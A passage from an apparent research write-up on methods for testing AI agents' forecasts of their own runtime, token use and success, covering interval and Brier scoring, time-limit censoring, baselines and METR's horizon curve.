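How much repeat runs help in testing forecasts of success depends heavily on the tasks. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases where an AI attempted a task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed. Further attempts at such tasks add very little information. By contrast, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in scores on long, specialized tasks to differences between runs of the same setup. A small pilot would show researchers how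 much results vary between runs on their own tasks.

### Scoring ranges

To compare ranges of different widths, Ouyang and colleagues used the interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a range from l to u with confidence 1 − a, and an outcome x, the score on a logarithmic scale is

ln(u/l) + (2/a) · ln(l/x) if x is below l,

ln(u/l) + (2/a) · ln(x/u) if x is above u,

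and just ln(u/l) if x is inside the range. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, a is 0.2, so the penalty is ten times the distance by which the range missed.

The compressing forecaster and the flat forecaster can each give 80% ranges that cover four of the five invented tasks and miss only the 3-minute one. The compressing forecaster's ranges run from the forecast divided by 2.5 to the forecast times 2.5, so each scores ln 6.25, or 1.83, for width. Its range for the 3-minute task starts at 4 minutes, which adds a penalty of 10 · ln(4/3), or 2.88. Its average score over the five tasks is 2.41. The flat forecaster's range is always 4 to 80 minutes, which scores 3.00 for width, and it gets the same penalty on the 3-minute task. Its average is 3.57, so the compressing forecaster has the lower, better score.

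The penalty is sized so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving its honest range, with a 10% chance that the true value falls below it and a 10% chance that it falls above. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that a run is equally likely to need any number of additional tokens from 500 to 1,500. On an ordinary scale, its honest 80% range of 600 to 1,400 has an expected score of 900, where lower is better. A range of 1,000 to 1,500 has an expected score of 1,750 because it misses half the time. Under the scoring rule in BAGEN, this overconfident range would have done better than the honest one.

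The logarithmic scale keeps long tasks from dominating the average. If a range for a 10-hour task ends an hour too early, the penalty in minutes is 600, while a range for a 10-minute task that ends at 5 minutes gets a penalty of only 50. The logarithmic scale correctly treats the second error as much larger. Forecasters still have an incentive to be honest when the scale changes. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that analyse company data, scores forecasts on a transformed scale and explains that a transformation that keeps numbers in the same order also keeps each number at the same percentile, so the best range stays the same. The researcher must choose the scale before seeing the outcomes.

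Measuring error on a logarithmic scale requires a rule for forecasts of zero, because their error is infinite. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable for forecasts in minutes, it answered "0" for two tasks and gave no number for six. Asking for seconds would probably avoid most zeros, and researchers can report missing answers separately.

### Scoring time and success together

The programmer mostly wants to know the chance of having a working date filter by a certain time, which separate forecasts of time and success don't give. A tester can ask agents for this chance directly. In the table, two agents forecast the chance of a correct result within 10, 30 and 60 minutes. The run ends after 22 minutes, and the filter passes its hidden tests.

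| | Within 10 minutes | Within 30 minutes | Within 60 minutes | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Cautious agent's forecast | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | |
| Squared error | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.113 |
| Confident agent's forecast | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | |
| Squared error | 0.810 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.272 |

The confident agent was right that it would succeed, but it scores worse because it expected to finish much sooner than it did. If the filter had failed its tests, all three outcomes would be 0. The cautious agent would then score 0.313 and the confident agent 0.872.

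An agent can't improve its expected Brier score at any of the times by exaggerating, so it can't improve its expected average score that way either. The three numbers also give separate forecasts of whether the agent will succeed within an hour and, if it does, how quickly. The cautious agent gives itself a 30% chance of having no correct result after an hour, and predicts that if it succeeds within the hour, it will most likely do so within 30 minutes.

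The choice of times affects the result. If every time is so long that the agent will certainly have stopped, the score measures only the forecast of success. A sensible rule would make each time a fixed multiple of the one before and base the times on how long other agents took on similar tasks. The researcher must not base them on the run itself, because they would then reveal part of the answer.

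### Failed runs and time limits

"How long will this take?" can mean the time until the agent stops or the time until it has a correct result. A failed run has only the first, so the agent's median and range should refer to when it will stop. That way, the test can include every run that ends by itself. The chances of success by each time cover the second meaning, and a failed run counts as 0 at every time.

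Scoring forecasts only on successful runs, as some researchers do, misleads a user who wants to plan time or money, because failed runs use both too. Suppose an agent succeeds at half its tasks in 10 minutes each and works for 40 minutes on each of the others before giving up. A forecast of 10 minutes for every task would be exactly right for the successful runs, but the average run takes 25 minutes. Lin and colleagues scored ranges only on successful runs, which is reasonable because they asked how much more the run would need in order to succeed.

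Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that all eight models solved with 100 that all eight failed, and found that the models generally used more tokens on the failed tasks. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about two million for Kimi K2. Leaving out failures would therefore hide much more of Kimi K2's token use than of GPT-5's.

Runs that a time limit cuts off are harder to score, because the researcher knows only that they would have lasted longer than the limit. Suppose an agent forecasts 30 minutes for each of five tasks that would take 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 minutes without a time limit. A 60-minute limit stops the last two.

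| How the researcher treats the two stopped runs | Bias factor |
|---|---|
| Lets them finish | 0.75 |
| Counts them as 60 minutes | 0.97 |
| Leaves them out | 1.50 |

The same forecasts look too low, nearly unbiased or much too high. The best solution is to remove the 60-minute limit, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did for natural runtimes. If that would cost too much, researchers can use survival analysis, which treats a stopped run as lasting "more than 60 minutes". Forecasts of the chance of success by 10, 30 and 60 minutes don't have this problem, because a run stopped at 60 minutes has not succeeded by any of those times.

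A limit can also be part of the task. In BAGEN, runs of the Sokoban puzzle could use at most 2,500 tokens, and going over counted as failure. Such a limit is fair if the agent knows it when making its forecast. But if many runs reach the limit, a forecaster can predict their durations easily by giving the limit as its answer.

### Baselines

Whether a typical miss factor of 2.6 is good depends on how varied the tasks are. The simplest baseline is to guess the median runtime of other tasks every time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko don't report how well this would have done on their 222 tasks, but their agents would probably have beaten it easily because the tasks mix quiz questions with research projects. A harder and more informative baseline is the median runtime of similar past tasks, such as the same agent's last 20 features for the same application.

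A baseline must not learn from the tasks used to test it. If three of a task's four runs go into the past record, that record nearly contains the answer for the fourth. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by keeping all runs of a task together, in either the training data or the test. Closely related tasks should also stay together.

When a single trial run is practical, it can also serve as a baseline. In Smékal's experiment, three trial runs reduced the median error from 36% to 29%, and ten reduced it to 25%, so most of the benefit came from the first.

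The best way to check whether an agent knows anything special about itself is to compare its forecast with another model's. If a second model reads the same task and forecasts the agent's runtime equally well, the agent's forecast may depend entirely on public information about the task. *rTaste* (2026) made this comparison for agents that designed research experiments and gave probabilities for the results. An outside model that saw only the starting paper and the written plans forecast about as well as the agents, with a difference in Brier score of 0.006 and a 95% interval that included zero. The agents scored 0.192 and the average of six outside judges 0.179, while the base rate from other experiments scored 0.240 (lower is better). The agents' forecasts were therefore informative, but doing the reading and designing the experiment gave them no measurable advantage. Agents might have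 more of an advantage when predicting their own runtime than when predicting experimental results.

### METR's curve as a baseline for success

METR's curve is a good baseline for forecasts of success because it needs only the agent's past results and an estimate of how long the task would take a person. Suppose the curve gives an agent a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person 12 hours and an 80% chance on tasks that take an hour. If adding a date filter would take a person an hour, the baseline forecast is 80%. An agent that reads the code before forecasting adds useful information only if its forecasts are more accurate than the curve's.

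The time a task would take a person is uncertain. METR (2026) found that about 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. The right answer from the curve is 65% if the date filter would really take a person four hours, and 90% if it would take 15 minutes.

Statisticians have also criticized the shape of the curve. It has only two adjustable numbers for each AI, so results on very easy tasks affect its predictions for very hard ones. METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. The change made the curve steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

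METR had already suggested that a more flexible curve would be better, but the flexible curves it fitted separately to each AI predicted success on unseen tasks no better than the original. Giving all AIs the same steepness, a simpler change, produced the best predictions. Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared steepness and added one flexible shape for all AIs, which is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. This did better on all 12 of their measures of prediction on unseen tasks. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the different curves are nearly the same, so a researcher testing a current agent could use the simpler curve with a shared steepness.

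Every version of the curve has a more serious weakness as a forecast for a single task. At the horizon, it gives every task a 50% chance of success, but an AI will nearly always solve some of these tasks and nearly always fail others. Under the simpler curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. A good forecaster could tell which tasks the AI will nearly always solve and which it will nearly always fail, so beating the curve is only a modest achievement.

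The curve also depends on which tasks METR included. Excluding tasks with public descriptions lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. A researcher should therefore fit the curve to earlier results on the same kind of task as those in the test, rather than use METR's published horizon.

A new model may have no earlier results, and estimating its horizon by extending METR's trend adds uncertainty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models of progress to METR's data and found that they fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. METR's own alternative curves changed those horizons by at most a factor of about two for recent models, so the size of the error remains in dispute.

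### What existing tests leave out

Of the nine evaluations related to time and budgets that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared, only their own and Garikaparthi's had models predict their own runtime. Neither required ranges or the chance of success by a given time. The table compares the larger tests of agents' forecasts with the protocol.

| Test | What agents forecast | What it does well | What it leaves out |
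|---|---|---|---|
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Minutes, before the run | Separate sessions, no time limits | Ranges, chances of success, repeated natural runs, a baseline for the forecasts |
| Bai and colleagues | Tokens, before the run | Four runs of every task | Ranges, minutes, chances of success |
| Lin and colleagues | Remaining resources and whether success is possible, during the run | Forecasts on replays of recorded runs | A stated confidence level, probabilities of success, ranges for failed runs |
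| Ouyang and colleagues | Tokens, before and during the run | Repeated runs, interval scores, the median of past runs as a baseline | Minutes, chances of success |
| *OWE-Bench* | Score on hidden cases, after the run | Analysis fixed in advance, 80% ranges | Forecasts before the run, minutes, cost |

Barkan, Kaddour and their colleagues asked for the probability of success, but not for how long success would take. The most useful next step would be to add forecast ranges, repeated trials and probabilities of success to AgentTime, which already has tasks, an outside clock and graders.

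Testing an agent's forecasts need not be very expensive. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's 666 natural runs cost about $10,000 at list prices, or $15 each. At that rate, testing one agent on 150 similar tasks and repeating 50 of them would cost about $3,000 for the 200 runs, plus the cost of the forecasting sessions and rented machines.
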